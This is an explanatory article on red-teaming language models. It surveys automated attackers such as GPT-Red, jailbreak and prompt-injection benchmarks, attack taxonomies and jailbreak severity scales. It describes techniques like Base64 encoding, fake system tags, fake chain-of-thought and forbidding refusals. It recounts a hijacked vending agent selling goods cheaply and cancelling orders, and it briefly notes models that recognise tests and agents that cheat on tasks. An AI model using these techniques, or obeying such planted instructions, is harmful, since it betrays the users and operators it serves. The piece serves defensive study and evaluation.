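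3. Training rewards GPT-Red when it causes a valid failure. It rewards the defender for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so the defender can't win by refusing to do anything.
4. Both sides learn from the results. As the defenders get better, the old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

OpenAI trains GPT-Red against many different defenders. Damianakis and Psounis report that when it trained against a single defender, its attacks collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. An attacker rewarded for success has little incentive to explore once it finds something that works. Varied defenders make this less likely, because a trick that beats one may fail against the rest. Narrow attacks are also a problem because OpenAI uses GPT-Red's output to train its production models.

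GPT-Red is a strong attacker. On the replica of IPI Arena, with scenarios it hadn't been trained on, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each side made, so some of this gap may reflect more attempts rather than more skill.

GPT-Red also works outside simulations. Andon Labs had installed a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulated copy to practise on, and GPT-Red then attacked the live agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

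After training on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI held the test environments out of training, but GPT-Red generated both the training and test attacks. The result is good evidence that the training worked against GPT-Red and weaker evidence that it would work against an attacker that uses different methods.

To keep attacks varied, Google rewards its Gemini 4 red-teaming system for finding new manipulation techniques rather than rewording old ones, according to Damianakis and Psounis. Without a rule like this, a thousand successful attacks might all exploit the same weakness.

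Damianakis and Psounis also cite a Google result in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts. When the attacker was limited to turn injection, which makes planted text look like a separate message in the conversation, the figure fell to 36%. A general attacker that had searched this technique thoroughly should have done at least as well, so the 60% overstated the model's robustness.

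### Tests by outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, which attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet together, both test models and help build tests that others use. More recently, the institute tested Mythos 5.2, the version of Anthropic's November 2026 model with looser safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, which covers those tests separately from Anthropic's own work on prompt injection. Two private evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, also tested Opus 5.5 before release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

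Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep its blocking classifiers on, as part of stricter security for external evaluations. This makes the tests closer to what customers will get, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the model resisted an attack or a classifier blocked it. It is also unclear how well the results apply to organisations in cybersecurity and biomedicine, which can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic ran its injection tests for the 5.1 models on Fable because most users get that version.

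Gray Swan and PromptArmor publish rankings of models from many developers. Both companies sell security services, so they benefit when customers worry about attacks. Gray Swan also supplies the attacker that Anthropic uses in its coding tests. Readers therefore have reason to want enough detail to check the companies' figures, though not to dismiss them.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. Some benchmarks measure jailbreaks, for example how often someone seeking help with chemical weapons gets past a model's safeguards in one attempt. Others cover indirect prompt injection or failures that occur without an attacker, such as agents cheating on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from inspecting them for the kinds of flaws researchers have found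 in public benchmarks.

The tracker also draws on Gray Swan's public competitions. In the November 2026 competition, 4,508 people sent the models 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which produced a break. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, produced any breaks. The break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates average over amateurs and experts, so they probably understate what a skilled attacker could do.

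PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor takes tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and adds attacks based on ones its threat intelligence team has discovered. The attackers' goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and manipulating systems without permission.

PromptArmor's attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases across the first 21 models it tested. On the current leaderboard of 22 models, Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 4.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 7.6%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5 at 10.0% each. The 95% confidence intervals of the top three overlap, so their order is uncertain. Grok 4.5's rate was 91.4%. PromptArmor argues that other benchmarks rely on simplified scenarios and outdated attacks. The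 results give this some support, since Opus 5 had a much lower rate on Gray Swan's benchmark, even with three times as many attempts. But the two companies' scenarios differ in so many ways that the age of the attacks may not be the main reason.

### Why most of the figures can't be compared

The table gives some of the main results. A dash means that the detail does not appear alongside the result.

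| Test | Model | Attempts | Safeguards | Unit of counting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan IPI benchmark | Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | Blocking classifiers, no probes | Chance of at least one success | 1.0% |
| Gray Swan IPI benchmark | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15 | Those of the public service, if any | Chance of at least one success | 9.2% |
| Shade, coding | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | Blocking classifiers, no probes | Scenarios | 77.5% |
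| Shade, coding | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | Blocking classifiers, no probes | Attempts | 9.26% |
| Shade, coding | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | Blocking classifiers and probes | Scenarios | 45% |
| Google's general adaptive attacker | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | – | Scenarios | 40% |
| GPT-Red, IPI Arena replica | GPT-5.1 | – | – | Scenarios | 84% |
| GPT-Red, direct injections | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | Attempts | 0.05% |
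| Gray Swan competition, November 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | – | – | Attempts | 0.3% |
| FrontierBreach | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | – | Test cases | 33.3% |
| FrontierBreach | Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | – | Test cases | 10.0% |

Red-team results can differ enormously depending on whether testers count attempts or scenarios. In the same runs on Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded in 9.26% of attempts but broke 77.5% of scenarios at least once. Neither figure can be calculated from the other. If every attempt had an independent 9.26% chance of success, a scenario's chance of surviving 200 attempts would be 0.9074 to the power of 200, which is practically zero. But 9 of the 40 scenarios did survive, so the successes must have been concentrated in the other 31.

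Attack success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol vary even more widely, from 0.05% to 33.3%. The lower rate is for single attempts at direct injection by an attacker whose output OpenAI had used to train the model. The higher rate is for test cases in which a different company planted attacks in office work. The two rates measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

Some rows in the table can reasonably be compared. The two FrontierBreach rows share their scenarios, attempts and effort setting, and the Shade rows that count scenarios isolate the effect of the probes. The two Gray Swan benchmark rows are harder to compare because the safeguards may differ. Even a matched pair can mislead if one model is better at recognising tests, which is a real possibility with the newest models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Mythos 5.2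 scored high for evaluation awareness in 43% of audit transcripts. Test environments are also not always as sealed as their designers intend. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic traced break-ins at three organisations to its models' test runs.

### Which attacks did they try?

A low success rate means more if the testers list the techniques they tried, and few of these documents do. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card breaks down the Gray Swan results by what the agent was doing and names the harms that attackers were trying to cause, but it doesn't break down the results by technique. It shows that attacks on computer use worked more often than attacks on coding, but not whether false claims of authority worked more often than disguised messages.

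In its account of GPT-Red, OpenAI names one class of technique, "Fake Chain-of-Thought", in which the injected text imitates the model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is useful because it ties an improvement to a particular weakness. However, OpenAI doesn't list the other classes that GPT-Red tried, and it describes the attacks as diverse without giving a measure of diversity.

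Damianakis and Psounis single out turn injection in Google's case, but they place Google's system among those that draw their strategies from sets that are unpublished or partly specific to the target. Its coverage is therefore difficult to compare with anyone else's, even though Google rewards variety.

Gray Swan's tracker lists nine risk areas, including security, data protection and loss of control. These are categories of harm, and one technique could appear in several. PromptArmor's published methodology includes an attack taxonomy and separate analyses of attackers' objectives and of the entry points through which attacks reach the agent.

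## How do taxonomies sort jailbreaks?

Testers need a list of techniques to report which ones they tried, but the published lists differ a great deal. Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 schemes for classifying jailbreaks and prompt injections, with 1,488 categories between them. One scheme lists 29 techniques and another lists five. The schemes differ mainly because they sort attacks by different properties.

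### One attack, five labels

Suppose the article the email assistant reads contains a passage in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. The decoded passage is an instruction, supposedly from Alice's manager, to send Alice a phishing link. An automated attacker wrote the passage after several earlier versions failed.

| What the taxonomy sorts by | Where this attack belongs |
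|---|---|
| Why safety training fails | The model reads Base64, but most of its safety training used plain text |
| How the text is built | Encoding, plus a claim of authority |
| How the text is delivered | Indirectly, through a web page |
| How the attacker found it | Automated search that adapts to the target |
| What harm it asks for | Fraud |

All five labels are correct, and they suit different readers. A risk manager may only need to know the harm, while an engineer deciding which tool results to filter needs to know the delivery channel. None of the labels measures the attack's severity, which requires a separate scale.

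Taxonomies commonly sort jailbreaks by harm, which doesn't help much with deciding what to test. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that encoding a request and wrapping it in role play can produce the same harm. If both go under one heading, nobody can tell which defence failed. *Guarding the Guardrails*, by Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, criticises existing taxonomies for either missing much of the variety in attacks or emphasising risks over techniques.

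Mixing the properties in one list causes more trouble, because a single attack can fit several categories. If a list has categories for role play, email and data theft, a role-play attack that arrives by email to steal data belongs in all three. Damianakis and Psounis found that 779 of the 1,488 categories at least partly described how the text was built, while the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal.

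### Sorting by why training fails

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, tried to explain why jailbreaks work at all. They proposed two causes.

One category of jailbreaks exploits competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. For example, an attacker might tell the model to open its answer with enthusiastic agreement. That instruction is harmless on its own, but a refusal is an unlikely continuation of such an opening.

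The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model's general training covers a far wider range of text than its safety training. The model may therefore be able to understand and answer a request in Base64 without recognising that it should refuse.

Wei et al. used these ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, and their combined attacks beat the jailbreaks then circulating online. Both models are long obsolete, but the argument about scale still matters. A bigger model has the same competing objectives and can process more kinds of disguised text. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo often couldn't interpret encoded requests, which gave it some accidental protection.

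Sorting jailbreaks by these two causes is too coarse for planning a test. Prompts in Base64 and prompts in a rarely used language both exploit mismatched generalisation, but a developer could train a model to handle one and leave it vulnerable to the other. The attack on the email assistant also arguably exploits both causes, since the supposed manager's order relies on the model's training to be helpful.

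### Sorting by mechanism

MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, released version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish et al., 2025) applied publicly known jailbreaks to prompts from the consortium's existing safety benchmark. Its main measure was the Resilience Gap, the share of safe responses to the original prompts minus the share under attack. A model that responds safely to 90% of the prompts normally and 70% under attack has a gap of 20 points. MLCommons reported that 35 of the 39 systems tested got a lower grade for jailbreak resistance than for safety, and that six of those were two grades lower on a five-grade scale.

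Goel and colleagues described attacks on text models as template-based, encoding-based or optimisation-based. An optimised template could fit two of these groups, because templates and encodings are features of the text, while optimisation is a way of finding that text.

In their February 2026 paper for version 0.7, Maple and colleagues criticised the earlier version's labels as largely descriptive or ad hoc. A developer could learn that its model did worse under attack, but not which kinds of attack were responsible. Well-known styles such as role play could crowd out less familiar ones. A later model might score better because it had improved or because the mix of attacks had changed.

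Version 0.7 sorts attacks by how the prompt manipulates the model, and it has four broad families:

- Direct overrides tell the model to ignore its rules or adopt a persona without them.
- Perturbations reword or misspell a request while keeping its meaning.
- Encoding and formatting attacks put the request in code, invisible characters or a rigid structure.
- Composite attacks rely on the arrangement of the prompt, for example by mixing safe and unsafe fragments.

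Each prompt has to fit exactly one lowest-level category, according to written rules. Testers must also be able to turn each category into runnable prompts. When a new kind of attack appears, it gets a new category, and the old prompts keep their labels so that results stay comparable over time.

The families aren't divided entirely by mechanism. The composite family includes automated searches for a prompt that works, so it is partly defined by how the attacker found the text.

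Version 0.7 has no scores. Goel and colleagues had planned a version 1.0 for early 2026, but MLCommons describes the February publication as "not a Benchmark release". Maple and colleagues explain that an automated judge can be accurate on average but unreliable on one type of attack. It might, for instance, fail to recognise a harmful answer written in code. Until testers measure the judge's errors for each type of attack, they can't tell whether a low success rate means that the model resisted the attacks or that the judge missed harmful answers.

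The taxonomy's bigger limitation for agents is that it covers only single English messages from users and excludes longer conversations and indirect prompt injection. It would cover the Base64 passage if a user typed it to get around the assistant's safeguards, but not if the assistant found it in an article.

### Sorting by role in a combined attack

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, sorts techniques by what each contributes to an attack. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums:

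- 23 core strategies carry the harmful request, for example as the missing part of a fictional document.
- 21 augmentations strengthen the attack, for example with a persona or a false claim of authority.
- 17 transformations change the form of the text, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image.
- 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first answer.

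An attack uses one core strategy, any compatible augmentations, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. This allows more than 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues mostly wrote their own versions of the techniques, because developers tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate publicly.

The list is the basis of FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack of these kinds reliably elicits help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

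In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested four companies' flagship models on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber). They assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak for a domain if it succeeded on at least 75% of that domain's requests.

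| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. On 600 responses that people had also labelled, the automated checkers missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failed attempts.

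The red-teamer's attacks worked much more often than the random ones, but mostly against the same weak points. For Grok and Gemini, the random attacks and the red-teamer's attacks did best in the same domains (rank correlation 0.93).

The random attacks vary the techniques independently, so Timm and colleagues could estimate how much each technique helps by comparing the success rates of attacks with and without it. Several techniques made no difference or slightly lowered the success rate. The red-teamer had left such techniques out and relied on a few effective ones.

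The average costs in the table are total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They may not reflect what an attacker would spend, because an attacker needs only one and many of the 63 found for Grok may be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who screens each candidate on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred.

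This model uses the list of techniques to give less weight to near-duplicate jailbreaks. It ignores any technique that all the candidates share, then calculates the overlap between two jailbreaks as the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either. If one uses techniques A, B and C and another uses B, C and D, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The estimated cost rises with the overlap among successful attacks, because overlapping attacks represent fewer independent ways to get past the safeguards.

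On this measure, a universal jailbreak cost an estimated $102–206 for Grok and $307–581 for Gemini in every domain except biology, where the estimate for both was over $14,200. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was over $14,200 in all five domains.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), concludes that costs vary more than a hundredfold, but it gets this figure by comparing two different measures, the $58 average and the $14,000 modelled minimum. If we use only the modelled costs and exclude biology, the stronger models cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to break as Grok and at least 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini. The gap is still very large, but the hundredfold figure doesn't hold for Gemini.

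The test provides little direct evidence about agents, because Timm and colleagues sent the attacks as chat messages to models without tools. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that other developers already know how to stop. Because of the expense, the test left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker learns from the model's responses, so a model that passes may still be vulnerable to them.

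### Sorting by what the attacker changes

PIAtlas, the prompt injection taxonomy by Damianakis and Psounis, covers attacks on agents but leaves out datasets that contain only jailbreaks. Goel and colleagues treat every jailbreak as a special case of prompt injection, so under their definition those datasets would belong in the taxonomy.

Damianakis and Psounis began with how a model handles an instruction, rather than with a pile of known attacks. Suppose the attacker's request is fixed, in this case to send Alice the link. What else in the text could the attacker change to make the assistant comply? They describe six decisions that a model makes about an instruction, each of which depends on a different part of the text. The six classes are the ways of interfering with these decisions:

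1. The model reads the text. Obfuscation puts the instruction in a form that the model understands but safeguards may miss, such as Base64.
2. It works out where the text came from. Structural spoofing uses formatting to imitate a trusted source, such as a notice from the mail system.
3. It identifies the instruction and ranks it against others. Instruction manipulation changes the command itself, for example by cancelling the user's task or adding a step to it.
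4. It weighs the reasons to comply. Social engineering gives it one, such as an urgent order from Alice's manager.
5. It judges the request in context. Scenario framing changes that context, for example by presenting the task as a game.
6. It chooses how to respond. Output coercion restricts the choice, for example by forbidding a refusal.

Damianakis and Psounis describe how models behave in six simplified steps, which they don't claim a neural network really goes through. They divide the classes into 34 techniques and 131 narrower sub-techniques. Scenario framing, for example, covers personas, simulations, fiction and games.

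The classes can link results that developers report under different names. In PIAtlas, for example, OpenAI's "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks and Google's turn injection are both structural spoofing. Only 8 of the 29 earlier taxonomies in the main comparison have a category for this class.

### Do the categories overlap?

PIAtlas separates its classes by labeling short stretches of text rather than whole attacks. When two definitions seem to fit the same words, the annotator asks which part of the attack those words change. A claim of authority in ordinary prose is social engineering, but the same claim made through a fake system tag is structural spoofing. Giving the model a persona is scenario framing, but an attacker pretending to be the boss is social engineering. The same words can belong to two classes only if one of them is obfuscation, because obfuscation changes how the words are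 written.

These rules make the classes fairly distinct, but some classes are more informative than others. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates (attack texts with a gap for the attacker's request) from public benchmarks. They found instruction manipulation in 99% of them, because every injection gives some kind of instruction, so this label does almost nothing to distinguish one attack from another. Damianakis and Psounis also acknowledge that merging social engineering with scenario framing would still make sense, so having six classes is partly a choice about the level of detail.

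The PIAtlas categories were checked by testing whether software would find similar groups without seeing the labels. An embedding model turned each template into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. Software then grouped the templates by those numbers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the groups scored 0.51 against the PIAtlas labels when the embedding model had instructions to focus on rhetorical strategy, and 0.36 when it didn't. Grouping the templates by their source benchmark scored 0.40.

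The support for the taxonomy is modest and comes mainly from comparisons within benchmarks. Pairs of templates from different benchmarks that used exactly the same techniques landed in the same group only 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.8% for random pairs. Each benchmark's writing style evidently affected the groups strongly.

### Would two testers choose the same labels?

Maple and colleagues consider a taxonomy usable only if different organisations would label the same prompt the same way. Otherwise, their success rates for each category can't be compared.

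PIAtlas used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to label its records. The first author then labelled 300 of the same records without seeing the model's answers. Their agreement was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, on a score that accounts for both missed and wrongly added labels and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Agreement looks weaker when the full set of labels must match, which happened for 87% of records on classes and 56% on techniques.

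The test had no second human annotator. It shows that a model with detailed written rules can largely reproduce the judgements of the person who helped write them. Two independent red teams might agree less often, particularly on techniques. Until someone tests this, comparisons between organisations are safer at the level of the six classes.

FAR.AI's report also gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This measures how well two people agreed on whether an attack had succeeded, not on how to classify it. Timm and colleagues built each attack from known techniques, so they didn't need to label it afterwards, but attacks from competitions or automated search still have to be labelled.

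### Can the list be complete?

A list of specific techniques can't stay complete for long. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) cites a count of more than 200 catalogued attacks and points out that a benchmark's coverage gap widens after release as new attacks appear. Timm and colleagues say their 67 techniques aren't exhaustive and plan to update the list.

Damianakis and Psounis expect the list of techniques to grow, but they argue that new techniques should fit into their six classes if the six decisions cover everything that matters about an instruction. As evidence, they report that none of the 1,488 categories in earlier schemes required a seventh class. They call the classes a heuristic and accept that a new kind of attack could prove them incomplete.

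The number is weaker evidence than it appears, because Damianakis and Psounis did the matching themselves and excluded the 709 categories that weren't about how the text was built. A new mechanism gets its own class only if it appears in at least three independent public sources or incidents and there is a distinct kind of defence against it. The newest attacks are therefore the least likely to have their own class.

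A taxonomy can also have a class for every attack but leave out what made some of them work. When Damianakis and Psounis classified 13 publicly disclosed incidents, none needed more than three of the six PIAtlas classes. But many of the attacks depended mainly on how the instructions were delivered, such as in a part of a web page that people don't see. PIAtlas deliberately excludes delivery, so agent testers also need a list of delivery channels. They need a jailbreak taxonomy for malicious users too, and a list of failure modes for harm that occurs without an attacker.

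### What if an attack combines several techniques?

Most attacks combine techniques from more than one class. In the PIAtlas data, the median benchmark template used three techniques from two classes, and 38% of templates used techniques from only one class. The six classes allow 63 combinations, of which 41 appeared in the data.

The taxonomies differ in how they classify a prompt that combines techniques. If a user had typed the Base64 message from Alice's supposed manager, MLCommons would need to decide whether the encoding or the claim of authority was the main mechanism, and version 0.7 sets the prompt aside if neither clearly dominates. This keeps the statistics tidy but excludes some of the attacks that testers most need to try. FAR.AI would record a transformation and an augmentation, and would expect a core strategy to carry the request. PIAtlas would label the message as obfuscation,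 social engineering and instruction manipulation.

Multiple labels describe the attack more faithfully, but they make success harder to interpret. If the message works, it counts as a success for all three classes, even though the assistant might have obeyed the same order in plain English. Testers can check by removing one technique at a time and rerunning the attack. FAR.AI's random combinations give a similar estimate of each technique's average effect across many attacks, although an average can hide a technique that helps only alongside another. Some techniques helped on average across both vulnerable models and all the domains, but others helped only in some cases, so a technique that adds nothing against one model may still be worth testing on another.

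## How is the severity of a jailbreak rated?

Suppose two people use the same role-play technique to get past Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. One gets a list of the services running on a public website, and the other gets working ransomware. Only the second jailbreak is an emergency, but a taxonomy of techniques puts both in the same category, and an attack success rate counts each as one success.

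The first case can happen because Fable 5's safeguards block some fairly harmless requests. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Its classifiers are meant to block everything in the first two, including requests to create ransomware or develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). As a precaution, they also block many low-risk dual use requests, such as scanning public systems. Anthropic calls these additional blocked requests the safety margin. A jailbreak that only unlocks requests in this margin gets past a safeguard but gives an attacker very little.

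Developers need to rank jailbreaks because they don't expect to stop them all. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Software companies have long been in a similar position with bugs, which they rate from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Anthropic modeled its own scale on CVSS.

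### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. Within days, US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it and obtained information useful for cyberattacks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, reports that Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the model. Resilient Cyber dates the order to June 12 and reports that it also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

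Anthropic disputed the jailbreak's severity, describing the case as borderline and the work involved as routine cyber defence. In its own tests, less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, could find the same vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit them in the same way. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, which CAISI verified. It announced Fable 5's return on June 30.

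Both sides may have had the facts right, since Fable 5 could have produced something useful to attackers that they could also have got elsewhere. But there was no agreed way to decide how much availability elsewhere should count. Anthropic proposed four criteria for rating jailbreaks in its June 30 announcement and published a draft scale based on them in July. It worked on the scale with Microsoft, Google and other companies, including Amazon, whose researchers had reportedly found the jailbreak.

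### Four axes and five levels

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating depends on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have.
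- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

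The first axis, capability gain, concerns expertise in hacking, while the third, ease of weaponisation, concerns skill with language models. Capability gain is highest when the output would help even an expert hacker. If a jailbreak took weeks of clever prompting but produced an exploit that no human expert would have found, it would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to tell which of the model's answers work.

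Scoring starts with capability gain. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. The other axes describe how widely and quickly attackers could use the gain, so they don't apply when there is none.

Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. Very different jailbreaks can therefore get the same total. For example, a secret, laborious technique that uncovers a single severe flaw might score 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes, while a mildly useful trick might score 1 on all four.

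Anthropic allows for cases like the first by letting assessors raise the calculated level, but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique has revealed a critical vulnerability in widely used software. They might also raise it if the developer has no near-term fix, or if the jailbreak is much more dangerous in combination with another open finding.

The floor also makes it harder for a developer to play down a jailbreak of its own model, but the developer still has some discretion because someone has to choose the four scores.

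### The same answer in 2021 and today

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a logging library used by a huge number of Java programs. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, and it became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw that month, and assumes that no other tool or model could have found it then. The jailbreak would be severe because it would let attackers into many systems through a flaw they couldn't otherwise have found.

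A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today is rated CJS-0 because it gives attackers no new capability. The flaw is well known, and every scanner detects it. The same model behaviour would have been rated as more severe before attackers' other tools improved.

A CJS rating needs a date because it can rise or fall even if the model doesn't change. Capability gain falls as other tools catch up, while discoverability rises if the technique leaks. If a developer rates a jailbreak only once, the rating could become too high or too low.

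The June 30 criteria count other, weaker AI models as existing tools. If Anthropic's tests were right, the jailbreak that led to the suspension would therefore have scored at or near zero for capability gain. The scale thus gives a decisive role to an argument Anthropic had made in its own defence, which is a reason to have outsiders do the scoring. I still think the argument is sound as far as it goes, because suspending a model does little to stop attackers who can get the same help from another one.

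The drawback is that one company's poorly protected model can lower the severity rating of a jailbreak in other companies' models. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of breaking different models suggest that this could matter in practice.

### A score that counts vendors

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a rival score from a bug-bounty programme for generative AI. It rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 using this formula:

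Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. RT reflects how well the technique carries over to other subjects, and FD reflects how dangerous the output is. For example, a jailbreak that affects two of five vendors and four of ten models, with an RT of 0.5 and an FD of 0.8, scores 10 × (0.10 + 0.06 + 0.15 + 0.24), or 5.5.

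The two approaches can rate the same jailbreak differently. If a jailbreak works on every major model, its 0DIN score rises, but its capability gain on Anthropic's scale might fall because an attacker could get the same help from any of those models. 0DIN's approach seems better for rewarding a researcher whose discovery affects many companies. Anthropic's is more useful to a government deciding whether to restrict one model, because it comes closer to measuring what the restriction would prevent.

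### Does the scale fit agents?

Anthropic's scale measures what an attacker gains from a model. This works well when a malicious user asks for an exploit, but much less well when an agent is hijacked. For example, a planted instruction might make the email assistant forward a private thread to a stranger. The leak could be a disaster for the user, but the stranger has learned nothing about hacking, so on a natural reading the capability gain is zero and the attack is CJS-0.

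Anthropic designed the scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, so a company that used it to rank all its red-team findings would put many of an agent's worst failures at the bottom.

In a related objection, the newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that ratings should account for what the model can access and do. The same jailbreak poses a very different risk in a customer service chatbot than in an agent with autonomous access to a company's production systems.

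*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the agent's actions on a scale from L0 to L6. At L0, the agent does only what the user asked, or refuses the planted instruction. For anything worse, a program checks each action in the run's record for misuse of privileges, then for effects outside the task's scope, and then for whether anyone can undo it. The run's grade is that of its worst action. A chain of actions that gets more serious at each step is automatically graded L6, as when an agent sends private content to an outside address and then deletes the sent message.

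On AgentDojo, one defence had an attack success rate of zero, but this scale still registered an action by the agent that leaked data outside the task's scope. The paper also tested a panel of frontier models as judges. Their grades mostly followed the same order as the program's, but the judges systematically missed the escalating chains, which are the most serious cases.

A grade based on an agent's actions in one test mailbox may not apply to an agent with different permissions. For example, an agent without permission to delete email can't delete the evidence. The grade also leaves out how easily another attacker could repeat the attack, which Anthropic's last two axes cover. A red team testing an agent could reasonably report both the grade and how easily the attack can be repeated.

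### What happened with software vulnerabilities

The newsletter Resilient Cyber considers Anthropic's four criteria a solid foundation but expects companies to misuse them, as they misused CVSS. For years, the US government set deadlines for fixing software flaws largely by their CVSS scores, which didn't reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system was exposed to the internet. The newsletter cites research that found choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines with a decision process that considers more context.

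Companies could adjust CVSS scores for their own circumstances, but Resilient Cyber says that most didn't, and it expects the same with jailbreaks. Anthropic's scale lets assessors raise a jailbreak's level when they think the rubric underestimates the real-world risk. But a developer often doesn't know which tools and data its customers have connected to a model, so it can't make all of these adjustments for them. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism.

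Resilient Cyber also objects to AI companies owning the scale that rates their products' failures. It would prefer that an independent organization maintain the scale, most naturally alongside the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which the security nonprofit OWASP is developing. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, so the recommendation isn't neutral, but the AI companies do have a conflict of interest.

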